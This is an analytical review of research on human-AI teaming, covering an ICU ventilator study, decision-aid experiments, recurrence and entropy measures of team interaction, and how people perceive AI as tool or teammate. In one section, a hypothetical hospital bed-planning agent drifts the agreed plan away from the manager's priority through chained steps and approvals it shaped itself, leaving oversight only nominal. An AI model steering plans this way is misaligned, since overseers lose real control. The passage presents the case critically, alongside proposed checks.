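*Human-AI teaming* (Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues, 2023) studied transactive memory in a setting much closer to clinical decision support. During their yearly simulation training, 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses at a large Swiss teaching hospital formed 45 teams of four. Each team had to diagnose and treat a mannequin with one of three conditions: a heart attack with a blocked heart rhythm, multiple injuries with a collapsed lung, or septic shock.

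The AI system was a ventilator that the staff already used at work. It continuously measured the patient's oxygen, carbon dioxide, lung mechanics and muscle activity, and automatically adjusted the breathing support, which doctors and nurses used to do themselves. Its readings could help the teams diagnose the patient, but it did not suggest a diagnosis, and the teams could solve the cases without it.

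An observer coded 9,850 events from video. The codes included getting information from the ventilator, getting information from a colleague, proposing a new hypothesis about the patient, and speaking up (contradicting what someone was saying or doing). Bienefeld and colleagues then calculated how often one kind of event directly followed another, compared with chance. They report this as a z-score, which is statistically significant above 1.96 or below −1.96. Two of the doctors on the research team had separately scored each team's treatment of the patient, so the researchers could compare the better and worse halves.

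| What happened next | 22 higher-performing teams | 23 lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|
| New hypothesis after information from the ventilator | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Speaking up after information from the ventilator | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| New hypothesis after information from a colleague | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Speaking up after information from a colleague | −2.06 | −1.92 |

In the better teams, a new idea or an objection was unusually likely to come next after someone had read the ventilator. These teams did not consult the ventilator, propose hypotheses or speak up significantly more often than the others, so a simple count of each behaviour would not show the difference. Interactive team cognition predicts this kind of difference in the order of behaviours.

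The result is much stronger for speaking up than for hypotheses. The hypothesis scores, 3.01 and 1.55, are close enough that the difference could be chance, but the speaking-up scores, 5.09 and 0.87, are not. (The paper gives a p-value of 0.012 for the 1.55, which is probably a misprint, since the correct value is about 0.12.) The calculation also pools the events of all the teams in each half, so a few talkative teams could have had a large influence.

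Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that staff keep quiet for fear of embarrassment or conflict, and that a ventilator helps them to object because it is easier to contradict a senior doctor with the machine's reading than with one's own opinion. They also warn that staff might then hide behind the machine and keep their own, equally valid doubts to themselves.

There are more ordinary explanations. A reading that has just changed is a good reason to reconsider the diagnosis, whether or not the device contains any AI. The observer recorded the use of other equipment separately, but the study's hypotheses compared the ventilator only with colleagues, so they do not test whether a plain heart monitor would have had the same effect. The negative scores for colleagues may also be weak evidence that people discourage ideas. If a doctor asks a nurse for the blood pressure, the next event is often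 another question, so a hypothesis is less likely to come directly afterwards.

The study was observational, so it cannot establish that using the ventilator this way made teams better. Good teams may simply know when a reading is worth discussing. The study also provides limited evidence about how transactive memory grows, because nobody had worked in the same team before and each team treated only one patient. But everyone had used the ventilator for at least six months, and for almost three years on average, so many of them probably knew the ventilator's behavior better than their teammates'.

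### From drone crews to decision aids

Most decision support involves one person and one system, while most research on team cognition concerns three or more members. Some of the lessons from the drone crews should still apply to a pair. An aid that does well when tested alone can do badly when people work with it. If it never offers information unprompted, its user has to know what to ask for. People also adjust to the systems they work with, so the effects of a poorly timed aid may be invisible in the first ten minutes and grow over a shift.

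Other findings do not carry over easily. A doctor alone with a diagnostic aid has no third member who can compensate for the aid or pick up bad habits from it. The doctor also has no one to speak up to, so the most striking result from intensive care has no direct equivalent. Flexible coordination also requires repeated exchanges. At the checkpoint, only one word passes between the officer and the software for each traveller, so they have nothing to reorganise. The research on drone crews applies there only if a designer lets the officer and the software pass work back and forth.

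Experiments with pairs have mostly tested the knowledge theory. In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2022) asked 90 people to decide whether to land a probe on Mars. Some saw only charts of the proposed flight path. Others also saw the dust storms, the satellite positions and the angle of entry. Each person made a decision, saw the AI system's advice, and could then change their decision.

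Before hearing the AI's advice, people who had seen the conditions on Mars typically chose the same answer as the AI 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 85 percent for people who had not. After the advice, people agreed with the AI about 90 percent of the time, regardless of what they had seen. The researchers conclude that awareness of the situation reduced over-reliance, because better-informed people had less need to switch to the AI's answer.

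The first half of this is convincing. The claim about over-reliance is weaker because the AI's answers were scripted and always right, so everyone who switched to its answer was correct to do so. Testing whether awareness protects people from bad advice requires an AI that is sometimes wrong. The AI also learned nothing about its user, so the sharing went one way.

In *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, Walsh (2023) varied whether a person and an AI had models of each other while making map-based decisions. Giving only one of them a model of the other both helped and hurt the pair's performance. Performance improved when each had a model of the other. Walsh also found that software could infer a user's abilities and preferred way of deciding from behaviour. These results are the best reason here to keep the knowledge theory for decision aids. They also suggest that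 there is a limit to how much training the officer can improve the checkpoint.

### When the AI system keeps changing

The computer pilot was too rigid, but an AI member that adapts may change too much. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (March 2026), Lou, Lu and colleagues argue that shared situation awareness may not stabilise a team whose AI member changes its plans, outputs and even priorities. Members normally maintain shared awareness by acting, noticing where their expectations differ and talking about it, which makes their pictures of the situation more similar. Lou and colleagues think this process depends on the task and the members staying stable long enough for the pictures to converge.

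Suppose a hospital manager and an AI agent are planning the use of beds for a week. On Monday they agree that emergency patients come first. The agent then reserves some beds for planned surgery. This looks harmless, but the agent plans twenty more steps around it before the manager has read the first of them. Each step makes sense given the one before, and the manager approves them. The agent treats these approvals as evidence of what the manager wants, although its own earlier proposals shaped them. By Thursday the two agree on how to use every bed, but their plan no longer puts emergency patients first.

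In this example, repeated interaction has strengthened a mistake. Lou and colleagues describe two further difficulties. A correction can go out of date, because an update or a change in the agent's priorities may remove the behaviour the person had learned to allow for. A person may also see that every output is coherent without noticing that the rules producing them have changed, so the person is still formally in charge but no longer oversees much.

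Lou and colleagues therefore want teams to check "projection congruence", or whether the person and the AI expect similar futures and give similar weight to competing goals. The manager could ask the agent what it would do if thirty emergency patients arrived on Friday, and compare the answer with their own. Lou and colleagues also recommend fixed points at which the agent must get fresh permission, such as before it extends a plan beyond the original task or commits resources irreversibly.

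The argument is conceptual, with no experiment, so it identifies ways a team could fail but does not establish how often teams do. Human colleagues also change their priorities, and human teams sometimes talk themselves into bad plans. Lou and colleagues reply that shared norms and accountability restrain people in ways they do not restrain an agent. That seems right, but the difference is one of degree, and an agent that keeps a readable record of its priorities could be easier to check than a colleague.

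The drone experiments also count against forbidding the AI to adapt, because an AI pilot that could not adjust to its crew helped make the whole crew rigid. If teams coordinate best between rigidity and instability, designers need an AI member that adapts when the situation changes and tells the others that it has.

The second requirement is especially important for transactive memory, the knowledge of who knows what. A nurse may have learned over three years that a ventilator reacts slowly to one kind of lung problem. This knowledge is useful, but a software update can make it false overnight, and the nurse will keep acting on it. The hospital can tell the morning shift what the update changed. Warning staff is harder when the system changes by gradually learning from its users, because nobody decided on the change and nobody knows there is anything to announce.

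## Measuring a team as a unit

Researchers usually measure a team by questioning its members one at a time. Each member rates the workload or describes the situation, and the researchers average the answers or calculate how closely they agree. A 2017 review by Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues found that such measures still dominated research on team cognition.

Averaging team members' questionnaire answers works badly when one member is a machine. At the checkpoint, the average would just be the officer's opinion. A language model could fill in a questionnaire, but its answers might have little to do with what determines its behaviour at work.

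Sensors have a similar problem. Researchers have studied whether teammates' heart rates or brain activity rise and fall together, but software has neither. The National Academies committee still thought an equivalent signal from inside an AI system would be more promising than a survey, but did not specify which one. At the checkpoint, candidates include the resemblance score and the picture quality.

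The other approach is to measure what passes between the members, which is where interactive team cognition locates a team's thinking anyway.

### Who tells whom what, and when

The basic method is to record a team at work, divide the recording into acts, and label each act with its time, sender, recipient and purpose. Software can now do part of this. Simpson, Nalepka and colleagues (2022), in *Conversation dynamics in a multiplayer video game with knowledge asymmetry*, used a voice detector to mark who was speaking in each 30-millisecond slice of a game. An automatic service transcribed the speech, and two people corrected the transcript. The researchers then labelled speakers and recipients by hand, with an inter-rater reliability of 0.87.

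Coordination also happens without speech. In *Comparing aggregated and nonlinear measures of coordinative behaviors*, Brodin, Fernlund and colleagues (2026) filmed groups of three people giving first aid after a staged car accident. They sorted coordinating behavior into four categories, based on whether it concerned actions or information and whether it was explicit, such as asking for a bandage, or implicit, such as handing one over before anyone asks.

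According to the National Academies committee, researchers use the flow of communication (who speaks to whom, and when) more than its content. Flow is much easier to collect, but flow data don't distinguish an observation about the task, such as "the jaw is in shadow", from an unrelated remark.

Simple counts of communication can also mislead. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) reports that human-AI teams communicated less often and more briefly than all-human teams, and suggests that this may have lowered their performance. Within the human-AI teams, the AI agent spoke more than the people did, which a total for the whole team would not show. In Simpson and colleagues' game, by contrast, teams whose players on the ground talked more did worse, even after the researchers allowed for task difficulty.

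### Recurrence and determinism

Counts ignore the order of events. Recurrence analysis, a method from physics, is used to find repetition in a sequence. The researcher compares every moment with every other moment and marks the pairs in which the team was in the same state. *Unidimensional and Multidimensional Methods for Recurrence Quantification Analysis with crqa* (Coco, Mønster and colleagues, 2020) describes the method and provides software for it.

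Two of its statistics appear in most team studies:

recurrence rate = pairs of moments in the same state ÷ all pairs of moments

determinism = recurrent pairs that lie on repeated runs of two or more ÷ all recurrent pairs

Suppose the officer (O) and the face-matching system (S) take eight turns, and we record only whose turn it is. Eight turns make 28 pairs. In the sequence OSOSOSOS, each party has four turns, which gives six pairs of O's and six pairs of S's. So 12 of the 28 pairs match, a recurrence rate of 43 percent. In OOSOSSSO, each party also has four turns, so the recurrence rate is the same.

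Finding determinism starts with sorting the recurrent pairs by how many turns apart they are. A pair lies on a run if the pair one turn earlier or later, with the same gap, also matches. In OOSOSSSO, for example, turns 2 and 3 are "OS" and so are turns 4 and 5, so the pairs (2, 4) and (3, 5) make a run of two. Turns 1 and 8 are both O, but that pair is isolated because no neighbouring pair matches.

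| Turns apart | OSOSOSOS: recurrent pairs | On runs | OOSOSSSO: recurrent pairs | On runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 |

Determinism is 12 out of 12, or 100 percent, for the first sequence and 6 out of 12, or 50 percent, for the second.

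Neither value is good in itself. An ordinary checkpoint produces the same alternation as OSOSOSOS over four travellers, except that the system goes first. The system displays a result, the officer responds, and the next traveller steps up. This pattern is perfectly deterministic but shows almost no teamness. OOSOSSSO could come from checking a single difficult traveller. The officer reports glare and asks for a new photograph, the system finds a poor match at the jaw, the officer tells it to ignore a scar, the system sends three short updates, and the officer decides. The same sequence could equally come from an officer and a system that aren't responding to each other's messages.

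A determinism of 50 percent is no more than chance would produce here, because the 70 possible arrangements of four O's and four S's have an average determinism of 56 percent. A researcher who reports determinism without comparing it with shuffled versions of the same sequence has not shown that the team had any pattern.

When states must match exactly, the recurrence rate depends only on how often each state occurs, so shuffling does not change it. Published rates are also hard to compare because researchers calculate them differently. Coco and colleagues' formula divides by all 64 cells of an eight-by-eight grid, including the eight that pair a turn with itself, and gives 50 percent for both sequences.

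### Entropy

Entropy measures how evenly something is spread over different categories. It is zero if everything falls into one category and highest if every category is equally common. *Assessing Team Effectiveness by How Players Structure Their Search* mentions that the entropy of the states themselves can help locate moments of difficulty. If a crew that normally moves among ten kinds of exchange uses only two of them for five minutes, its entropy falls, and something has probably gone wrong.

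In recurrence analysis, entropy usually refers to the lengths of the repeated runs, and researchers read a high value as a sign of complex or flexible behaviour. That reading can be wrong for short sequences. OSOSOSOS has three runs of different lengths (six, four and two), so its entropy is as high as three runs allow. OOSOSSSO also has three runs, but all have a length of two, so its entropy is zero. By this measure, the strict alternation is more complex. Coco and colleagues consider the usual measure less accurate for many sequences of categorical data, so they offer another version based on the areas of blocks in the grid.

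### Teamness or the rhythm of the task

These statistics relate to performance differently from one study to the next, which suggests that they don't measure a general quality of teams. Brodin and colleagues summarise earlier work in which medical air transport teams did better when their communication had higher determinism and lower entropy, and nuclear plant crews handled a simulated crisis better with simpler interaction patterns. The drone crews, by contrast, did best when they were neither rigid nor unstable.

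*Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar, 2026) reports a result closer to the drone result. Thirty-five cadets and student veterans worked in a simulated command centre to protect a convoy, with a decision aid that drew their attention to events they had missed. Scores were highest at moderate levels of recurrence and determinism, although the result for determinism held only in the first of two trials. Higher entropy was associated with better scores, the opposite of the result for the medical teams. But the study analysed where an individual commander looked on a map display divided into 21 areas. Its measures describe one person's attention, and the same values would need a different interpretation if they came from a conversation.

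Brodin and colleagues found that groups with a higher recurrence rate gave worse first aid, while the total time spent on each kind of coordination did not predict its quality. They conclude that studies need measures of how coordination unfolds over time. Their recurrence rate can't support this conclusion because, with exact matching, it would be the same if the moments had happened in any other order. The recurrence rate may have predicted performance when the totals did not because it preserves information the totals lose about which person did what at the same time as whom.

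The sample was also small. Two of the sixteen groups had too little recurrence for the software to analyse, though the reported degrees of freedom fit sixteen groups better than fourteen. There were possible outliers, and one person did all the coding. Still, the researchers' explanation for the negative result is sensible. A group can do well with little teamness when the task requires little teamwork. Three people were looking after two casualties, the experts scored only the first aid, and someone pressing on a wound does not need to coordinate much.

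Simpson and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that a statistic can change with the task while the team stays the same. Ten teams of four played a game in which three players on the ground herded robots across a desert. The fourth, a drone operator, could see everyone's position on a map. In some rounds, fog hid the robots from the players on the ground. In those rounds, the same teams had higher recurrence and determinism and took longer to finish.

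The fog may really have increased teamness, since the players on the ground now depended on the operator, so the statistics may have measured a real change there. But doubling the number of robots from 9 to 18 also raised the team's recurrence rate, although nobody needed anyone else's information more than before.

The result also depended on whom the researchers counted. In fog, recurrence rose for the team as a whole but fell among the three players on the ground, because the operator did more of the talking. Simpson and colleagues also report that recurrence was linked to better performance in the whole team and worse performance among the players on the ground. But the coefficients they print for the rate of catching robots are negative in both cases, so this reversal may be a mistake.

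Researchers can check for task rhythm by building false teams. They could pair the officer's record from Monday with the system's record from Tuesday, line them up traveller by traveller, and calculate the same statistic. If the false pair scores as high as the real one, the score comes from the checkpoint's routine. Comparing busy hours with quiet ones would also help, since a long queue changes everyone's timing.

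### Disrupting a team on purpose

Researchers can get more direct evidence of interdependence by deliberately disrupting a team's work. They let the team settle into its work, change something, and record how each part responds and how long the team takes to recover. The National Academies committee describes a method by Gorman and colleagues (2019) that measures the human and machine parts of a system before, during and after such a disruption to show how they depend on each other.

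At the checkpoint, a researcher could switch on a lamp that throws glare across the camera. A good officer would soon start moving travellers to one side, but the software would go on comparing spoiled photographs. The researcher could then replace the officer with one who works at half the speed, and the software would not change. These two simple tests would show that the dependence runs one way. Recurrence analysis of the undisturbed checkpoint would not reveal this.

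The disruption has to affect coordination, not just add work. In some rounds of the herding game, an extra robot appeared near the end. It slowed the teams down but had no detectable effect on the recurrence or determinism of their conversation, probably because the players already knew how to deal with one more robot.

In *Measuring team situation awareness in decentralized command and control environments* (2006, reprinted in 2017), Gorman, Cooke and Winner turned the idea into a measure called "coordinated awareness of situations by teams". When the situation changes, an observer notes which members noticed the change for themselves, who told whom, and who then acted, and compares this with what the situation required.

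This measure suits human-AI teams well because the observer scores what the machine passes on and does, without having to ask it what it knows. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research relevant to remotely operated ships, reports that human-AI teams score significantly lower on the measure than all-human teams. That claim is too general, because the drone crews with a computer pilot did not do significantly worse than the novice crews when obstacles came up.

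The measure's main weakness is that somebody must decide in advance what a good response would be. This is easy when the experimenter planted the obstacle, but much harder in a hospital, where the staff may disagree afterwards about who needed to know.

### When the AI speaks once per case

Most decision aids take one turn for each decision. Over 400 travellers, the system and the officer at the checkpoint would take 800 alternating turns. Determinism would be 100 percent whether the officer studied every face or pressed "approve" without looking up, so the sequence could not be used to tell an excellent officer from one with automation bias.

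Chatbots have the same problem, although they produce far more text. In an ordinary chat the user and the model take turns, so the order of speakers is always OSOSOSOS. Dividing a long answer into points would break up the alternation, but then the statistic would depend on how the researcher divided it. Researchers therefore have to code what each turn does, such as asking a question, reporting doubt, correcting an error or changing a plan.

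More detailed codes help less at the checkpoint. Suppose a researcher records "match", "mismatch", "approve" and "veto", and 396 of the 400 travellers get a match followed by an approval. Determinism will again be close to 100 percent, this time because nearly all the travellers are honest.

The time the officer spends on each face is more useful. If the officer takes longer when the hidden resemblance score is close to the threshold, they are evidently still comparing faces, but if they slow down only when the screen shows "mismatch", the software's result is probably determining which faces they examine carefully.

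Cross-recurrence analysis extends this to two sequences. It measures how often one party's states match the other's after a delay, which can suggest who follows whom. Coco and colleagues warn against treating the one who goes first as the cause. For example, a parent may deliberately stay a step behind a child, which wouldn't show that the child is in charge.

If the software at a checkpoint receives no input from the officer, the officer cannot influence it, so a high score for mutual influence there is suspect.

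### Laboratories, games and hidden people

Researchers have mostly developed these measures in simulators, where they can repeat a situation exactly and record everything. The drone simulator has supplied much of the evidence. *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium*, for example, combines data from three experiments that all used it. Using the same simulator makes the results easier to compare, but harder to extend to work that isn't divided among a pilot, a navigator and a photographer.

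The teams are usually new as well. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 studies of people working with AI agents and found that few looked at how teams form or how they improve in the long run. Brodin and colleagues had good reason to use strangers, because bystanders at an accident usually are. But one session with novices is a poor guide to how an officer will work with the same software over several years. Simpson and colleagues did somewhat better by having each team play four 90-minute sessions and analysing only the last.

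The stakes in laboratory studies are also too low. Cohen and colleagues point out that no simulation of combat vehicles can realistically or ethically make people feel the risk of war. A participant who lets an impostor through a pretend checkpoint loses nothing. Researchers also have to include many impostors in each hour to record enough mistakes to study, whereas a real officer may not meet one for weeks. Both differences affect how carefully people check, and therefore how much they depend on the software.

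Games such as *Minecraft* and *Roblox* cost less than purpose-built simulators and can record play in great detail. Simpson and colleagues' server stored the state of the game 90 times a second. Many people also already know how to play, so inexperience is less of a problem. But Cohen and colleagues note that it is often hard to learn how commercial games and language models work, and that the open models they had in mind in 2023 performed considerably worse. If an AI member does something strange, the researcher may be unable to tell whether the team or the software's maker was responsible.

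Researchers often use Wizard-of-Oz studies because the machine they want to study does not exist yet. Cohen and colleagues call the difference between the AI researchers imagine and the AI they can build the "assumption gap". Their example is a map of the parts of a face that most influenced a face-matching result. The maps available in 2023 made no demonstrable difference to how well people and software performed together in simulations, even though such a map sounds like a helpful explanation.

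A hidden person playing the AI will pause, notice confusion and repair misunderstandings without meaning to. Unless a strict script prevents this, measures of teamness such as the recurrence and entropy of the conversation will reflect a human team rather than a human-AI one. Using a hidden person is still a good way to find out whether an ability would be worth building, but it is less necessary than in 2023 because language models can now hold the conversation themselves.

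Even a realistic simulation with a real AI system can leave out conditions that matter in practice. The National Academies committee describes an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions. It proved unusable in clinics in Thailand because of conditions that the earlier tests had not included.

### Measuring teams automatically

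Coding an hour of teamwork by hand can take days, which is too slow for a system that is supposed to respond to its team. In 2012, Gorman and colleagues were already analysing communication in real time to detect disruptions. But in 2023, Cohen and colleagues wrote that successful automated data collection for human-AI teams was virtually non-existent or unpublicised.

*Time-Dynamic Semantic-Activity Entanglement* (October 2026) tracks a team's conversation in virtual reality by combining how much each person speaks with how similar their statements are in meaning. This addresses the weakness of flow measures, since two people who talk equally about different things would no longer look well coordinated. However, the method used transcripts that people had checked, so nobody knows how accurate it would be with the errors of automatic transcription. The paper does not treat a high value as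 proof of good collaboration. *TRIBE* (August 2026) tried to predict a team's performance from its communication. A good prediction would be useful to a trainer, but it would not measure teamness, because skilled people can perform well with little need of each other.

The decision aid in Jei and colleagues' command centre already uses live measurement. An eye tracker takes 60 readings a second, and if the commander has missed an important event, such as the loss of a drone, the aid displays a warning. Scores were about nine points higher out of 100 when the warning also had a sound, though this only just reached statistical significance. Unlike the face-matching software, this aid changes what it does in response to its user. The dependence therefore runs in both directions, if only in a limited way. (The researchers calculated recurrence and determinism afterwards, so the aid did not react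 to those.)

Letting an aid react directly to such statistics would be risky, because it could raise its team's recurrence rate by asking the same question every two minutes.

### What to record in a deployed system

An ordinary log, with the software's result and the officer's final decision, is not enough to support a claim about teamness, because it leaves out what each would have decided alone and how each responded to the other. A study of a deployed aid would have to record:

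- everything each party passed to the other, with times, including what the screen displayed and what the software calculated but did not show;
- what the officer did without speaking, such as moving a traveller out of the light;
- what each would have decided alone, at least for a sample of cases;
- which officer worked with which version of the software, over months;
- the conditions of the task, such as the light, the length of the queue and the proportion of doubtful passports;
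- how both parties responded to a few planned disruptions;
- whether the final decision was right, kept separate from the measure of teamness.

The separate decisions are the most awkward to collect. Having to commit to an answer before seeing the system's result changes how an officer normally works, so researchers should ask for this only in a random sample of cases. Sampling makes the study slow. If one traveller in a hundred led to an answer that neither the officer nor the system would have given alone, and the officer answered first for one traveller in twenty, the researchers would find one such case in every 2,000 travellers.

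Disruptions need care too, because nobody should degrade the camera's images while real impostors might be in the queue. The airport could use test travellers in a closed lane, or wait for disruptions that happen anyway, such as low sun or a software update. An update that reaches some lanes a week before the others is especially useful, because the remaining lanes provide a comparison.

Officers may also object to the recording. A log detailed enough to measure teamness also shows who glanced at a passport for half a second, and officers who expect their manager to see it will behave differently. For the study to measure how they normally work, the airport would have to agree beforehand not to use the log to discipline them.

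## Seeing an AI system as a teammate

A log of the checkpoint can record every exchange between the officer and the face-matching software, but not what the officer thinks of the software. Two officers could leave identical logs even if one regards it as a partner and the other as a kind of scanner. Teamness concerns the exchanges, although debates about AI "teammates" are often about how the officer sees the software.

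### Four things that people confuse

Cohen and colleagues distinguish four concepts. Anthropomorphism, ethopoeia and teammate-likeness describe one person's thoughts or behaviour, while teamness describes the group. Any of the four can occur without the others, as in these invented cases.

| Term | Meaning | A case without the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | Attributing human characteristics to something that is not human | An officer believes the software has a grudge against men with beards. He never speaks to it and thinks of it as an obstacle. |
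| Ethopoeia | Treating a machine with the manners due to a person, without believing it is like one | An officer says "thank you" to the screen out of habit. If a colleague asked, she would call it a machine for comparing pictures. |
| Teammate-likeness | The degree to which a person perceives an AI system as a teammate | An officer counts the software as the second member of his lane, much as a handler counts a search dog. He does not think of it as human or talk to it, and it still displays only one word. |
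| Teamness | The degree to which a group's interactions show team-level properties | An officer and a more capable system question each other and reach answers that neither would have given alone. She thinks of it as a good instrument and types her commands without a "please". |

Clifford Nass and colleagues used the word "ethopoeia" in 1993 for the way people apply social habits to computers. According to Cohen and colleagues, people may speak politely to a machine, call it "she" or avoid criticising it because this makes the interaction easier, and later describe it as an object. An officer's politeness to the software therefore doesn't show that the officer thinks it is human-like.

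Wynne and Lyons introduced teammate-likeness in a 2018 paper, defining it as how far a person sees a system as an altruistic, interdependent, emotive and communicative partner "rather than simply an instrumental tool" (quoted in Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues, *Working With AI*, 2026). Altruism and emotion are human characteristics, so anyone who rates a system highly on every part of the definition is also anthropomorphising it. The officer who compares the software to a search dog could rate it highly on only some parts, such as interdependence. When studies find that teammate-likeness and anthropomorphism are correlated, this is partly because their definitions overlap.

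### Perceptions and team properties

Cohen and colleagues use these distinctions to answer critics who think designers should present AI only as a tool. Their argument has four steps:

1. Critics warn that portraying AI as a teammate gives people dangerous or misleading expectations.
2. Expectations exist in the minds of individual people.
3. Teamness is a property of the interactions between people and AI.
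4. Evidence about expectations therefore does not settle whether people and AI can have teamness.

This argument is a good reply to the claim that a person and a machine cannot be a team because people do not see machines as teammates. The officer who types curt commands to a capable system is a counterexample. The argument is much weaker against critics who object to the word "teammate" because of how it affects people's behavior. They can accept all four steps and still advise against the word, and Cohen and colleagues themselves say that the warnings have some basis.

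The separation also matters less if perceptions change interactions. A rumour that a bank is failing reflects what its customers believe, not the state of its accounts, but the accounts will soon change if enough customers withdraw their money. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which the way a team works affects how its members see each other, and this affects how they work together next time.

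Suppose the face-matching software could answer questions. An officer who saw it as a partner might ask for a second photograph, get a useful result, and start asking more often, while an officer who saw it as a scanner might never ask. The second officer and the software would then never reach an answer that neither had alone, so the same software would have more teamness with the first officer. Perceptions can change only the interactions that a design allows, so this loop can't start at the ordinary checkpoint, where the software has no way to respond.

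The critics' warnings are therefore relevant to teamness to the extent that a label changes people's perceptions and those perceptions change their behavior. Experimenters have studied the effect of labels more directly.

### Changing the label

Hoffmann and colleagues asked people to imagine a day's work in recruiting or science with the help of an AI system. Some read a description of the AI as a tool and others as a teammate. After exclusions, 217 of the 484 participants remained, and 150 of these had read about an AI rather than a human assistant. These 150 rated the AI as a teammate on seven statements, as a tool on seven others, and on a scale from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate).

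The descriptions made almost no difference. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average teammate rating was 2.68 among people who had read about a teammate and 2.56 among those who had read about a tool. On the line, the averages were about 31 and 28. Most people evidently thought of the AI as a tool whichever description they read. But with groups of 65 and 81 people, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more, and the difference in teammate ratings was about 0.15 standard deviations. The wording is therefore unlikely to have a large effect, but it could well have a small one.

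People who saw the AI more as a teammate reported more team cohesion, with a correlation of 0.80. The experiment failed to change how people saw the AI, so this correlation doesn't establish Hoffmann and colleagues' claim that seeing AI as a teammate leads to higher cohesion. The two questionnaires also cover nearly the same thing. One of the teammate statements was "The AI and I together form a social unit", and one of the cohesion statements was "I have a good relationship with the AI". After a correction for measurement error, the correlation would be about 0.9, which suggests that the two questionnaires largely measured the same attitude.

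People's tool and teammate ratings had a correlation of −0.21, so people who saw the AI as a teammate were only slightly less likely to see it as a tool. Researchers who make participants choose between the two words may be creating a contrast that the participants don't see.

*What's in a Name?* has larger samples, including a survey of 751 employees who used AI at work at least once a week. They rated how much they saw their AI as a tool, a support and a teammate. They also rated how much it seemed to have agency, such as planning and setting goals, and conscious experience, such as having feelings. Seeing the AI as a teammate was associated with attributing more agency and conscious experience to it than seeing it as a tool was.

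In the first of its two experiments, 485 students read that a person or an AI was joining their team, either as a "teammate" or as a "support". Students rated the AI's agency at an average of 4.68 out of 7 when it was called a teammate and 4.35 when it was called a support, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The label had no detectable effect on how much conscious experience they attributed to the AI, or on how they rated a human newcomer's mind. The result for human newcomers is plausible, because people already know roughly what to expect of a person but know much less about what to expect of an unfamiliar AI.

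The second experiment used the sharper contrast between "tool" and "teammate". The 505 students attributed more agency and more conscious experience to the AI teammate than to the AI tool. Students who thought the AI had more agency were keener to work with it, and through this route the teammate label raised their intention to do so by 0.13 points. Through other routes, the label lowered the same intention by 0.35 points. The researchers suggest that fear for one's job might be one of these routes, but they did not measure it. Overall, the label made no significant difference on two of the three measures of acceptance.

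The students in both experiments probably noticed the label more than employees would. The researchers removed almost half of each sample for failing checks on whether they had read the scenario attentively (876 students became 485, and 950 became 505). Many employees would skim an email announcing a new "AI teammate". The students also never worked with the AI, so the experiments don't show whether the effect would last through a week of using it.

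A system's actions may influence whether people see it as a teammate more than its label does. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Tokadlı and Dorneich in which people rated an AI system as more teammate-like when it signalled its actions within their working environment than when it worked on a separate screen.

### The Teaming Perception Scale

In April 2026, Attig and colleagues published a questionnaire on whether a person feels part of a team with an AI system. People rate nine statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree). A second version replaces "the agent" with "the person", so researchers can compare AI partners with human ones.

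| The team | Oneself | The partner |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and I were a team. | I contributed to achieving the common goal. | The agent contributed to achieving the common goal. |
| The agent and I worked together towards a goal. | I put aside my own goals in favor of the agent. | The agent put aside its goals in favor of me. |
| The agent and I supported each other. | I supported the agent. | The agent supported me. |

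The statements about the partner come close to measuring teammate-likeness, while those about the team measure a person's own estimate of teamness, which can be wrong. For example, an officer who approves every "match" without looking might sincerely agree that he and the software supported each other, because it saved him so much effort.

To test the scale, 94 students played *Hanabi*, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on limited hints from their partner. Each student played two games with another student, two with a program whose rules came from human play, and two with a program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score). The students did not know whether a partner was human while they played, but they found out before filling in the questionnaire.

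| Partner | Team statements | Self statements | Partner statements | Whole scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Rule-based program | 4.4 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Self-taught program | 2.8 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

On the whole scale, the difference between the other student and the rule-based program was not statistically significant. A program can therefore give people nearly as strong a sense of being in a team as a human stranger does, at least when people find out what their partner is only after playing. The two programs differed by about one standard deviation, far more than the effect of changing the description in Hoffmann's study. The comparison is rough because the questionnaires differ, but a designer who wants people to see software as a teammate should probably work on how it behaves before working on what it is called.

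The scale may partly measure how good the partner is, since people may be reluctant to call a partner a teammate if it loses them the game. The self-taught program had learned by playing with the rule-based one, and programs trained this way tend to make more mistakes with unfamiliar partners. Across all the samples, ratings on the team and partner statements correlated more strongly with the partner's perceived competence (nearly 0.7) than with its perceived warmth.

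The statements about oneself worked badly. Students rated themselves about the same with every partner, including one they thought hardly helped. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer related questions, averaged 0.55 for these statements, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. It averaged 0.91 for the team statements and 0.77 for the partner statements. The statements about putting aside goals were a particular problem because *Hanabi* players share a goal by design. Attig and colleagues therefore advise caution with the statements about oneself.

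They also gave the scale to 182 people who checked facts in encyclopaedia articles with four versions of a chatbot. One version corrected errors, another also supplied sources, the third also simplified the text against the user's wishes, and the fourth failed to help. The self statements were more consistent here than in the card game, probably because people could choose how much effort to put in.

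The paper covers 409 people, but only these 276 filled in the Teaming Perception Scale. The other 133 were electric car drivers who used a Tesla trip planner, the only decision support system among the three. Attig and colleagues did not give them the scale because the planner has no noticeable agency, and they think people must see some agency in a partner before they can feel part of a team with it. Giving drivers the scale would have tested that idea. If many had agreed that they and the planner were a team, that would have been evidence against it. The scale has therefore not been tested on software like the checkpoint's.

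### From perception to interaction

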